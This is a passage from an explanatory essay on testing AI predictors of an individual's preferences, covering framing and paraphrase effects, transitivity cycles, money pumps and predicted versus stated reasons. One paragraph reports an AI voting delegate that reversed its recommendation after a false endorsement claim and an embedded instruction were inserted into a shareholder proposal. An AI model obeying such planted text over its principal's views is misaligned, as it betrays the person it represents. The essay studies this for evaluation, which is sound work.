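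The direction of the flips can also reveal an effect that doesn't show in the flip rate. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, gave a questionnaire to 1,141 simulated Koreans, several times in a fixed order and once in random order. When asked whether they used short-form video, 13.6% changed their answer between two identical runs and 32.1% changed it when the order was random, so the order mattered. When asked whether they paid for subscriptions, 11.3% and 14.7% changed, a much smaller difference, but the random order moved the share of subscribers far more. Between identical runs the changes nearly cancelled out, and the share went from 40.1% to 39.0%. With random order it rose to 49.8%. If Ana's 12 flips all moved the same proposal down, the tester should look at them again even though the total is unremarkable.

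### What happens when the words change

Recent models answer paraphrased moral questions fairly consistently. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave three leading models 50 medical dilemmas, each with two reasonable treatments. They reworded the phrases that carried the ethical conflict, changing 20% to 100% of the words, and asked each version ten times. On average, fewer than 9% of answers departed from the model's usual choice, compared with 3% when the wording was identical, and the difference was not statistically significant. Answers changed much more often when they reversed a phrase's meaning, for example by having the patient prefer the other treatment, so the models were not simply ignoring the text. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports agreement of 90–100% for five leading models, but on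 only ten paraphrase pairs.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, worked with 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They made small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, and these flipped 7.5% of the verdicts of four models. They put average repeat noise at 8.3% and concluded that small edits do little beyond it.

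This comparison understates the effect of the small edits because the two rates are measured differently. The 8.3% is the share of cases in which three identical runs were not unanimous, while the 7.5% compares a single run with the majority of three. A single extra run disagrees with that majority less often than three runs fail to be unanimous (between a third and two-thirds as often, if there are two possible verdicts). Repeat noise would probably be about 3% to 6% if it were measured in the same way as the flips, so the small edits did have some effect. A tester can avoid this problem by calculating both rates with the same number of runs and the same rule.

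### What happens when the emphasis changes

When van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold the dilemmas from a different point of view, 24.3% of verdicts flipped, far more than variation between repeated runs can explain. Third-person retellings flipped 27.3% of verdicts, compared with 21.3% for first-person retellings without the forum's jargon.

Bang and colleagues compared simulated people with real ones from an earlier experiment, in which Americans read short news-style messages about topics such as crime or health care and then said how much the government should spend on those topics. On average, a message moved real people's answers on its own topic by 0.10 standard deviations, and moved the answers of people simulated from demographic profiles by 0.64. The simulation predicted well which messages would have more effect on which topics, but it exaggerated the size of the effects. The team's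 own method reduced the figure to between 0.39 and 0.48, which is still several times the real effect.

Training a model to pass one of these tests may not help with another. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small model to argue better about moral dilemmas. Before training, reversing the order of the options flipped 14.3% of its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas. After training, it flipped 6.6%. But the share of everyday advice posts in which the model accepted the user's framing rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. A developer who reported only the order test could say that the model had become twice as consistent.

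Andrew Hall, a political scientist, describes a failure of this type in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*. Hall gave a language model an account of Hall's views on how companies should be run, and asked it to advise on shareholder votes. As a hard case, Hall chose a proposal that Microsoft report on the human rights risks of its AI systems. The delegate recommended voting against it, for the reasons Hall would have given. Hall then added to the proposal a false claim that major investors and advisers supported it, and an instruction to the delegate to vote in favour. The delegate reversed its recommendation, although the additions didn't change what Microsoft was being asked to do.

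This is not a clean framing test, because the added text contained an instruction as well as a claim, and Hall doesn't report how often the delegate's answer to the original text varied. Someone who trusts large investors might also have good reason to care what they support, but Hall thinks a delegate should look at what a proposal requires and discount claims about who is behind it. By that standard, the delegate's first answer was right and the reversal was an error.

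Hall also built an adviser to imitate ISS, a firm that recommends how shareholders should vote. The adviser agreed with ISS on more than 90% of 35 real proposals, but this rate changed noticeably with small changes to the adviser's instructions, such as whether they emphasised "long-term shareholder value" or "stakeholder accountability". A tester who varies only the questions would miss this effect. The tester can also reword the description of Ana that the predictor receives, and her predicted ranking should stay the same.

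### What happens when the format changes

Kamal and colleagues cite 2024 warnings from Röttger and colleagues and from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that models' survey answers depend on the order of the options and on whether the model has to pick one. Later studies have examined longer answers and tried to separate the causes of these effects.

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested whether a model favours the same values in short and long answers. They gave 1,360 everyday dilemmas to five families of small models. For the short answers, a model chose between two actions, each standing for certain values. For example, disclosing an illness might stand for honesty, and keeping quiet for privacy. They inferred the model's ranking of 301 values from its choices. For the long answers, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments with the most important first, and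 Nair and Wang inferred the ranking from how early each value appeared.

The two rankings were only weakly correlated. Long answers of different lengths also agreed poorly with each other, although those with 10 and 20 arguments were closer to each other than to those with 5. Nair and Wang sampled ten long answers to each question to measure how much they varied. One model, OLMo, varied so much that noise may explain part of its inconsistency. Some of the disagreement in the other models may come from the method, since choosing an action and ordering arguments express a preference in different ways. Still, organisers who ask for a one-word answer about Ana can't assume that a full page would show the same priorities.

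Yes-or-no questions can introduce their own biases. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked ten leading models about 20 moral dilemmas, in about 1.35 million separate conversations. A model that says yes to "do you approve?" should say no to "do you oppose?", but many did not. Huang varied the order of "yes" and "no", and also tried neutral labels such as A and B. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an apparent bias of −0.91 with its reasoning turned off, almost entirely because it favoured the word "no" and whichever option came last. GPT-5.6-Luna, also with its reasoning off, seemed almost unbiased at −0.08. With neutral labels, however, it strongly favoured whichever answer affirmed the question (0.42), a bias that a test swapping only "approve" and "oppose" would have missed.

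Huang also let the models state their decisions in free text and had another model record them. These decisions correlated well with numerical ratings of the same options (median 0.87). In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, 55% of verdicts changed when the models answered freely. But this condition changed the task as well as the format, because it removed the request for a verdict along with the list of options, and 21% of the free answers gave no clear verdict. Asking for the explanation before the verdict, a smaller change, still flipped 22.8% of verdicts.

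The tester also has to convert free-text answers back into choices, and mistakes in this step look like flips. When two people sorted a sample of the free-text answers from van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study into five verdicts, they agreed on only 66.1%. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring that rejects correct answers worded with synonyms. If the predictor writes "extended surgery hours" and the tester's software looks for the word "clinic", the software may wrongly record a changed choice.

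### When the test itself is at fault

Testers sometimes use the same model to prepare the variants and to answer them. Chandak and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to pick out the phrases they reworded, and also tested it along with two other models. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to write and check the paraphrases, and also tested it. A model may handle its own phrasing better than a council official's, which would make the test too easy. It may also make the same mistake at every stage. If it drops an "up to" from a sentence and misses the change when checking, it may approve the pair and then answer both versions identically, although a careful reader would not.

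Van Nuenen and Sachdeva avoided this by having Gemini write the variants and leaving it out of the models they tested. Testers can also repeat the test with paraphrases by different writers. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025), a study of whether models had seen certain books in training, repeated its test with paraphrases from two unrelated model families. The models' ranking didn't change, but each model's score stayed the same or rose. A flip rate may also depend on who wrote the paraphrases, so the tester should use at least two writers, preferably including a person, and report a separate rate for each.

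The other fault is to average over paraphrases and treat the average as stable. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes writing 6 to 20 versions of each question in the World Values Survey and merging the answers, which gave more repeatable results. But suppose a predictor ranks the flood barriers second when the question mentions homes protected, and seventh when it mentions homes left to flood. The average of 4.5 will be much the same if the test is repeated, but anyone who asks a single question will still get second or seventh. The average also depends on the tester's choice of questions, since three wordings about protection and one about flooding would give 3.25.

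Averages over many questions can also hide changes in individual answers. Across 13 models, Faghih and colleagues found that paraphrasing usually changed overall accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points, while up to 23% of individual questions went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Averaging over people has the same effect. In Kim and Cho's study, about two-thirds of the variation in the answers of one model, EXAONE, was repeat noise, yet three complete runs of its simulated panel differed by only 0.1 percentage points in overall error. That may be good enough for estimating how many Koreans use a service, but Ana's ranking is a prediction about one person. The tester should list the flips for each comparison next to any average, so that the organisers can see whether their description of the barriers changes the barriers' place in the ranking.

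## What does a transitivity test measure, and when is a cycle an error?

Framing and paraphrase tests put one question to the predictor in several wordings. A transitivity test keeps the wording fixed and compares the answers to different questions. Write x ≻ y for "Ana would rank x above y". *Transitivity* requires that, for any three proposals,

x ≻ y and y ≻ z ⇒ x ≻ z.

Ana's ten proposals form 45 pairs, so the tester asks 45 questions, and the answers cover 120 sets of three proposals. Each set involves three questions with two possible answers each, and two of the eight possible combinations are cycles. A predictor that tosses a coin for every pair will therefore produce cycles in about a quarter of the sets, or 30, and will produce none only about once in ten million attempts. If a predictor's answers contain no cycles, they fit a single ranking and almost certainly don't come from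 guessing, but that ranking may not be Ana's.

The number of cycles is a poor measure of how much has gone wrong. Suppose 44 of the 45 answers fit a ranking and the predictor reverses the remaining pair. If the two proposals are neighbours in the ranking, the reversal only swaps their places and creates no cycles. If they are first and last, it creates eight, one with each of the other proposals. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives an example with 102 numbered shapes, where a single reversal can produce one cycle or a hundred. The tester should therefore also report the smallest number of answers that would have to change to remove every cycle.

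### Cycles that come from noise

A predictor can have a consistent ranking of the proposals and still produce cycles, because its answers vary from one attempt to the next. Let e be the chance that any one answer goes against its ranking. Three answers form a cycle if only the answer about the highest and lowest of the three proposals is wrong, or if only that answer is right. The probability is

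e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

The repeat noise, which is the probability that the same question gets different answers when asked twice, is 2e(1 − e). The expected number of cycles is therefore 120 times half the repeat noise. In the earlier example, answers to identical questions flipped 10% of the time, so noise alone could produce about six cycles. Six is a high estimate, because noise mostly affects close comparisons, which create few cycles when they flip.

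To separate noise from real inconsistency, the tester can ask each question many times. Write P(x, y) for the share of answers that put x above y. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that

if P(x, y) ≥ ½ and P(y, z) ≥ ½, then P(x, z) ≥ ½.

Regenwetter and colleagues show how this way of allowing for noise can mislead. In their story, a student regularly lets his adviser choose between two meeting places. Two times in three she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. The student thinks she is irrational, but she always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her ranking is consistent on each day, and the cycle appears only when the student pools her choices across days.

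Another adviser picks the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. These choices pass weak stochastic transitivity, but no mixture of rankings can produce them. On at least 80% of occasions he must rank the alumni centre above the library and the library above the coffee shop, so he should pick the alumni centre over the coffee shop at least 80% of the time. The general rule is the *triangle inequality*:

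P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

For the second adviser, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1.

A predictor that is unsure about Ana can be in the first adviser's position. Suppose it gives equal probability to three rankings: clinic, bus, barriers; bus, barriers, clinic; and barriers, clinic, bus. It should then give a probability of two-thirds that she would put the clinic above the bus, and the same for the bus above the barriers and the barriers above the clinic. These probabilities are consistent. But if the tester demands one-word answers and the predictor always names the more likely option, it will produce the same cycle every time. Each answer is more likely to be right than wrong, but they can't all be right if Ana has a ranking. It is better to ask for probabilities and apply the triangle inequality, and to ask for a complete ranking if the organisers need one. With more than five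 options, a set of probabilities can satisfy every triangle inequality and still fit no mixture of rankings, so passing does not quite prove consistency.

Language models' own choices sometimes look like such a mixture. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models repeatedly compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. In nearly every case, a single ranking with independent noise could not explain the cycles, and a mixture of several rankings often predicted new choices better. This need not mean that the models contain several sets of values, because OLMo 3 7B needed nearly five rankings for city populations, where only one is correct. Variation in a predictor's answers about Ana could similarly reflect real uncertainty about her or just unsteadiness.

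Neither rule for repeated answers catches a predictor that guesses. If every share is ½, weak stochastic transitivity holds and the triangle inequality gives ½ + ½ − ½ = ½, well below the limit. The tester therefore still needs the simple count of cycles, which would be about 30 for a predictor that guesses.

### Do people's own preferences form cycles?

If people's preferences often formed cycles, a cycle in the predictions could be accurate. The best-known evidence comes from Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), which begins with a rule of thumb an employer might use. If two applicants' intelligence scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer picks the more intelligent one, and otherwise the more experienced one. Suppose three applicants score 120, 122 and 124, and the lower an applicant's score, the more experience they have. The employer will pick the first over the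 second and the second over the third, but the third over the first.

Tversky designed five gambles to encourage people to use this rule. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 as the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Each card showed the chance as a black sector on a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He screened 18 Harvard students, kept the eight whose first choices suggested a cycle, and had them choose between each pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by his test. One described choosing the larger prize when the chances of winning were close and the better chance of winning when they were far apart. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

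Tversky's significance test was faulty, though. Regenwetter and colleagues report that Iverson and Falmagne corrected it in 1985 and found only one significant violation. Regenwetter and colleagues then applied the triangle inequality to Tversky's data and also found one. They repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles, giving 54 sets of results. Two showed significant violations, both from the same student, and chance alone would produce two or three. Another student's answers to one set of gambles satisfied every triangle inequality, but 49 of the 200 triples of choices were cycles, about as many as coin tosses would give.

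Other researchers have since found more evidence of real cycles. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed Tversky's experiment and four repetitions of it, including the one by Regenwetter and colleagues. Of the 90 people with full data, 41 were best described by models that violate weak stochastic transitivity, and 27 by models that violate the triangle inequality. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries for which a cycle can be the most common pattern, even after allowing for noise. So some people seem to have cyclic preferences, but the researchers chose options likely to produce them, and participants in two of the five experiments Ranyard and colleagues analysed had also been selected because they showed signs of cycles. These results don't suggest that Ana would often have cyclic preferences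 among options such as a night bus and a clinic.

### Could a considered judgement contain a cycle?

Tversky's students chose quickly, and they might have changed their choices if someone had shown them the cycle. The *money pump* is an argument for changing them. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) traces the argument to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, and *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defends it at length.

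Maurice, the traveller from Broome's example, prefers Rome to the Alps, the Alps to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome. Suppose he has a ticket to Rome. He swaps it for staying at home, swaps that for a ticket to the Alps, and then pays £10 to swap the Alps for Rome. He is back where he started with £10 less. The argument that his preferences are irrational needs four premises:

1. He prefers Rome to the Alps strongly enough to pay £10 for the swap.
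2. At each offer, he compares only the two trips in front of him.
3. Going to Rome with £10 less is worse for him than going to Rome, which he could have done by refusing every offer.
4. If someone's preferences lead them into a certain loss that they could have avoided, those preferences are irrational.

Critics usually attack the second premise. If Maurice knows the whole series of offers in advance, he can refuse the first one. *Money-Pump Arguments* concedes that foresight blocks this version, but argues that others still work. In one, Maurice can pay £10 for Rome now or wait. If he waits, he can take the Alps or wait again, and if he waits again, he can choose between staying at home and going to Rome for free. He works backwards. At the last step he would stay at home, so at the middle step he would take the Alps. He would rather pay £10 for Rome than get the Alps, so he pays for a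 trip he could have had for free.

Maurice could avoid this by resolving at the start to wait twice and then take Rome, but at the last step he would have to act against his preference for staying at home. Gustafsson thinks this solution has serious problems when it is spelled out. One can also reject the fourth premise and blame the trading instead of the preferences. But Maurice has a problem even if nobody offers him a trade, because whichever of the three options he picks, he will prefer another.

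A cyclic predictor causes a similar problem for the organisers, because whoever sets the order of comparisons decides the result. Suppose it puts the clinic above the bus, the bus above the barriers, and the barriers above the clinic. The organisers compare two proposals, then compare the winner with the third. If they start with the clinic and the bus, the barriers win. If they start with the bus and the barriers, the clinic wins. If they start with the barriers and the clinic, the bus wins.

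The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels deny that "better than" has to be transitive. A series of alternatives could start with a year of torture, then three years of slightly milder pain, then nine years of pain that is slightly milder again, and so on down to a faint ache that lasts for an enormous time. At each step, the longer and milder pain seems worse than the one before. Yet the faint ache seems better than the year of torture, however long the ache lasts. Temkin explains this by arguing that what matters in a comparison depends on which options are being compared. Between two similar pains, duration may matter most, but between torture and a faint ache, intensity may outweigh any difference in duration.

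One reply is that some comparison in the series must be false even if nobody can say which, just as removing grains of sand must at some point destroy a heap. Another is that people can't imagine millions of years of mild pain, so their intuition about the last comparison is unreliable. Broome holds that transitivity is part of what comparatives mean, just as if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. Temkin can answer that goodness, unlike height, may not have a single scale. These replies don't settle the dispute, but the example depends on a long series of options, each nearly identical to the next, and Ana's ten proposals don't form one.

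A cycle can also arise when a person treats criteria as votes and prefers whichever option wins on most of them. In 1954, the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between three possible marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Each candidate came first on one criterion, second on another and third on the last, and 17 students' choices formed a cycle. Ana's choices could form one too. She might rank the options clinic, bus, barriers by number of people helped; barriers, clinic, bus by harm prevented; and bus, barriers, clinic by benefit to the poorest district. The clinic then beats the bus on two of the three criteria, the bus beats the barriers on two, and the barriers beat the clinic on two.

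But counting votes ignores the size of the differences. Helping 9,000 people rather than 90 counts the same as helping 91 rather than 90. If Ana instead scores each proposal on each criterion and adds up the weighted scores, ranking the proposals by total can't produce a cycle, because "greater than" is transitive for numbers. A week of study gives her time to notice the cycle and decide how much each criterion matters. A predicted cycle is therefore probably an error about her considered judgement, even if it correctly describes her quick answers.

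### When neither option is better

Ana might finish the week unable to say whether the clinic or the barriers should come first. She may think they are equally good, or she may find them *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. We can distinguish these cases by slightly improving one proposal. Suppose the barriers would protect 91 homes in 100 instead of 90. If she had judged the two proposals exactly equal, she should now prefer the barriers. If she still can't choose, she finds them incomparable.

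Forcing someone to choose between options they find incomparable can produce a cycle. Ana prefers barriers that protect 91 homes to barriers that protect 90, but she can't rank either version against the clinic. If she has to choose, she might as well toss a coin each time. A quarter of the time, she will put the 90-home barriers above the clinic and the clinic above the 91-home barriers. These answers form a cycle with her real preference for the 91-home barriers, although two of the three answers don't express a preference.

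For this reason, Regenwetter and colleagues recommend avoiding forced choices in transitivity tests. The tester should let the predictor answer "equal" or "she would not be able to choose", and report how often it does so, since a predictor that never picks an option never produces a cycle.

### Testing language models with ladders

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that coherent values emerge in language models as they grow. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty, and asked which outcome each model would prefer. They checked sampled sets of three outcomes for cycles. Cycles were rarer in more capable models and made up less than 1% of the sets for the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

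They presented each pair of outcomes in both orders and averaged the answers. When a model always picked "A", whichever outcome had that label, they treated it as indifferent between the two, and their fitted scores then predicted its other choices better. But a 50–50 split can also result from incomparability or a strong bias towards one position.

Averaging can create a ranking that the separate answers don't support. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as fairness or loyalty, at one of six levels of severity. Each model compared all 21 pairs of principles at every level and in two orders of presentation, which gave 60 sets of choices. Weak stochastic transitivity held in 60% of the sets, but only 22% fitted a mixture of rankings. Reversing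 the order of presentation changed the ranking, or the pattern of transitivity violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Yet when the answers were averaged over order and severity, four of the five models had a clear ranking, and the four rankings were almost identical. Mazeika and colleagues did not average over different scenarios in this way, so the problem may explain only a small part of their result.

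Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the claim more directly. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' set and wrote a "ladder" of seven versions for each, from worst to best, with the original in the middle. After checks, they kept 100 ladders. They compared every version with 30 fixed statements from outside its ladder, 20 times each, half in each order. If a model prefers the fourth version to some outside statement and the fifth version to the fourth, it should also prefer the fifth to the outside statement. Write p₁ to p₇ for the share of times the model picks each version over the same outside statement. The model preserves the order if

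p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

Each model produced 3,000 such series. The 16 model configurations preserved the order in 59.5% of them on average, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1%. When the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time, but their comparisons of those versions with something else often didn't reflect the improvement.

Six of the models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer:

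| Model | Order preserved, reasoning off | Order preserved, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped all the GPT-5.4 models considerably but made GLM-4.5-Hybrid worse. Larger models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both conditions, and the small Llama-3.1-8B preserved the order in 60.0% of series without reasoning.

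A single different answer out of 20 can make a series fail the test, so some failures are probably noise or arbitrary picks between incomparable options. The lowest score, 10.1%, came from a model without chat training that Ajayi and colleagues scored by its exact probabilities, where even a tiny dip counts as a failure. The test also passes a series in which nothing changes from the worst version to the best. Opus 4.6 with reasoning preserved the order in 80.1% of its series but showed a statistically reliable trend in only 58.0%, so at least a fifth of its series passed without one. Reasoning also made such trends rarer in all three GPT-5.4 models, so part of its apparent benefit may come from flatter series. Opus 4.6 had also written the ladders, which may have given it an advantage.

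These results weaken the claim that coherent values emerge with scale, but don't refute the finding that larger models produce fewer cycles. Most pairs in a varied list of 500 outcomes are far apart in value, and a model can rank a kayak below a fall in global poverty without having precise values. Ladders test fine differences, where inconsistency is more likely. Ajayi and colleagues compared different sizes within only one family of models, and they suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones may make them more coherent. Neither study tested the newest models. The evidence so far suggests that large models choose consistently between very different outcomes, but not that their choices stay consistent when an outcome changes slightly.

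In all these experiments, models were asked for their own preferences, not for predictions about a person, so the percentages don't show how often a predictor would contradict itself about Ana. Telling a model to speak for someone else can change its choices a great deal. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various American politicians, the preferences it gave as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those it gave as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with those it gave as Donald Trump. These correlations don't show whether any of the imitations was accurate or free of cycles.

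The ladder method does carry over. The tester could describe barriers that protect 60, 65, 70 and so on up to 90 homes in 100, and ask for the probability that Ana would rank each version above the clinic. That probability should never fall as the barriers improve. Ana has to confirm beforehand that each step is an improvement. She might say, for example, that longer clinic hours help only up to a point, because after that the same few nurses would have to cover too many shifts. A predictor would then be right to rank the clinic lower as its hours increased past that point.

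The tester also has to guard against series in which the prediction never changes. A predictor that ranks the barriers fifth whether they protect 60 homes or 90 never breaks the order. To catch this, the tester can include at least one improvement that Ana says would change her ranking and check that the prediction changes too.

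## Must the predicted reasons match the reasons the person gives?

Framing, paraphrase and transitivity tests use only the predictor's verdicts. But a predictor that can predict what Ana would decide might also be able to predict why, so a tester can ask it for her reasons and compare them with the ones she gives.

Before seeing any answers, the tester writes a fixed list of reasons that could count for or against a proposal, such as cost, noise, safety and the number of people helped. The predictor then states whether Ana would support the night bus, and why, without seeing anything she has said about it. Ana answers the same questions separately. Somebody who doesn't know who gave which explanation then scores both against the list, giving each reason +1 if it counts for the proposal, −1 if it counts against and 0 if it plays no part.

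If A is the set of reasons Ana mentions and P is the set the predictor mentions, their overlap is

|A ∩ P| / |A ∪ P|.

If Ana mentions cost and noise, and the predictor mentions cost, safety and the number of people helped, they share one of four distinct reasons, so the overlap is 1/4. The tester has to check separately whether they agree that a shared reason counts for or against, because "cheap" and "expensive" are both about cost.

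Ana hasn't spent a week with the budgets, so she can explain only her response, not her considered judgement. For this test, the predictor should predict her response and her reasons for it, even if the organisers ultimately want her considered judgement. Otherwise a mismatch could mean only that the week would have changed her mind.

Suppose Ana opposes the night bus because it costs too much. The test has four possible outcomes:

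| The predictor's answer | Verdict | Reasons | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| She opposes it because it costs too much | Right | Right | The predictor may understand her, or may have guessed a common objection |
| She opposes it because it would be noisy | Right | Wrong | The predictor may go wrong as soon as the proposal changes |
| She supports it despite the high cost | Wrong | Right | The predictor knows what matters to her but gives it too little weight |
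| She supports it because it would help nurses on night shifts | Wrong | Wrong | The predictor may be relying on her former job instead of her views |

Tests that check only verdicts miss the second outcome. If the national government offered to pay for the bus, Ana might start to support it, but a predictor that attributed her opposition to the noise would still predict that she opposed it.

### Predicting why people would buy a sunscreen

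*Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (Pandey and Jajoo, 2026) reports a test of this kind on 94 Indian women aged 22 to 40 who had recently bought sunscreen. Each woman read descriptions of three products: a herbal sunscreen for 499 rupees, a dermatologist-developed one for 699, and one from a Korean luxury brand for 1,299. She rated how likely she was to buy each product from 1 to 5, then wrote why, which produced 282 ratings with explanations.

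Language models coded the explanations without seeing the ratings. The main list had seven reasons: price, trust in the evidence, natural ingredients, luxury appeal, suitability for Indian skin and weather, feel in daily use, and safety. A woman who found a product too expensive got −1 for price, and one who thought it worth the money got +1.

Pandey and Jajoo then trained a statistical model to predict the ratings and tested it on women whose answers were not in the training data. Using only a woman's background, her sunscreen habits and the product description, the model's predictions were off by 0.863 points on average. Adding her coded reasons reduced the average error to 0.625.

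Next, they asked a language model to predict the reasons. It received the same background information and product descriptions, but not the woman's ratings or anything she had written about the products. For 30 difficult cases, they gave the statistical model these predicted reasons in place of the real ones and compared the results with two controls.

| Reasons given to the statistical model | Average error |
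|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.278 |
| None | 1.760 |
| Real reasons shuffled between cases | 1.853 |
| Predicted by the language model | 2.276 |

The language model's reasons were worse than no reasons, and worse than reasons from another person or for another product. The language model found 62.5% of the reasons the women gave, but only 21% of the reasons it listed were theirs, so it listed about three times as many as they did. It often repeated the product's selling points. One woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin, which counts against the product on both evidence and natural ingredients. A simulated explanation might count natural ingredients in the product's favour, because the description presents them as an advantage. The statistical model would then predict a high rating from someone who had rejected the product.

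The study is small and covers one type of product. Its 30 cases were chosen for difficulty, so the model would probably do better on average. The model also had little information about each woman, whereas a predictor for Ana might have years of her letters and messages. Language models also coded the women's explanations, so some of their actual reasons may be miscoded. The women explained their ratings after giving them, and somebody who has just rated a product 1 out of 5 will probably write about its faults, even if something else put her off. Part of the improvement from 0.863 to 0.625 may therefore come from explanations that fit the rating rather than from reasons that led to it.

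### Plausible reasons that belong to nobody

Models have similar trouble with explanations of visual preferences. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, took 29 studies in which companies had asked 2,073 people to choose between designs, mostly for websites and apps. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 simulate the participants. GPT-4.1 picked the same favourite design as the real participants in 53% of tasks and GPT-5.2 did so in 65%, but the difference between the models could be due to chance.

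The simulated explanations differed from the real ones whether or not the choices matched. People often pointed to a specific difference between the designs, or said how a design made them feel. The simulated explanations tended to contain praise for general qualities such as clarity, and sometimes for the visibility of buttons that were identical in every option. Some people openly disliked all the designs, but no simulated explanation expressed this. Kuric and colleagues compared groups, so their results don't show how often a model gets one person's reasons wrong. But an explanation that would suit almost any participant is no evidence that the prediction reflects anything specific to Ana.

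Invented reasons can make predictions more accurate. Joshi, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Language Model Personas via Rationalization with Psychological Scaffolds*, asked 100 Americans 30 survey questions and had them explain their first nine answers. GPT-4 then predicted the other 21. It was right 39.4% of the time when given only people's demographic details and first nine answers. Adding the explanations people had written raised accuracy to 48.5%. Adding explanations that a language model had made up for the same answers instead raised it to 46.7%, which was not statistically significantly different from 48.5%.

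The model that made up these explanations was given the answers it was explaining, while the one in the sunscreen study had to predict reasons without the ratings. That may account for much of the difference in results. Joshi and colleagues warn that a plausible reason may not be the person's actual reason. So even if a predictor's verdicts improve when it writes out Ana's reasons first, those reasons may be wrong.

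### Do people know their own reasons?

The test treats Ana's explanation as the standard. The best-known case against doing so is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one experiment, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

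In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon". This made them more likely to say "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of students who gave the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. Almost none mentioned the word pairs as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

People also reported influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving students found the extract, yet 86% of those who had read the description said that it had increased the emotional impact. Students who had not read it guessed that it would have increased the impact, and their guesses closely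 matched the reports of those who had.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe what influenced them and instead infer what would plausibly influence somebody, as an outsider would. A predictor can therefore pass the reasons test without knowing anything about the person. If Ana explains her opposition to the bus with a common theory about why people oppose buses, a predictor with the same theory can match her explanation.

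The experiments don't show that people are always wrong about their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The reasons people gave may also have been real causes that mattered more than the one under study. *Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 philosophical article on the stockings experiment, objects that researchers have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes. A shopper might correctly report that she compared how the stockings felt, without knowing why the last pair felt best.

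Ana's decision about a bus also differs from a choice between identical stockings, where there is no good reason to prefer one pair. She can read the budget and notice that the cost bothers her. Her explanation is more likely to be right when the real influence is obvious, and Nisbett and Wilson accept that people's reports are often accurate in such cases.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

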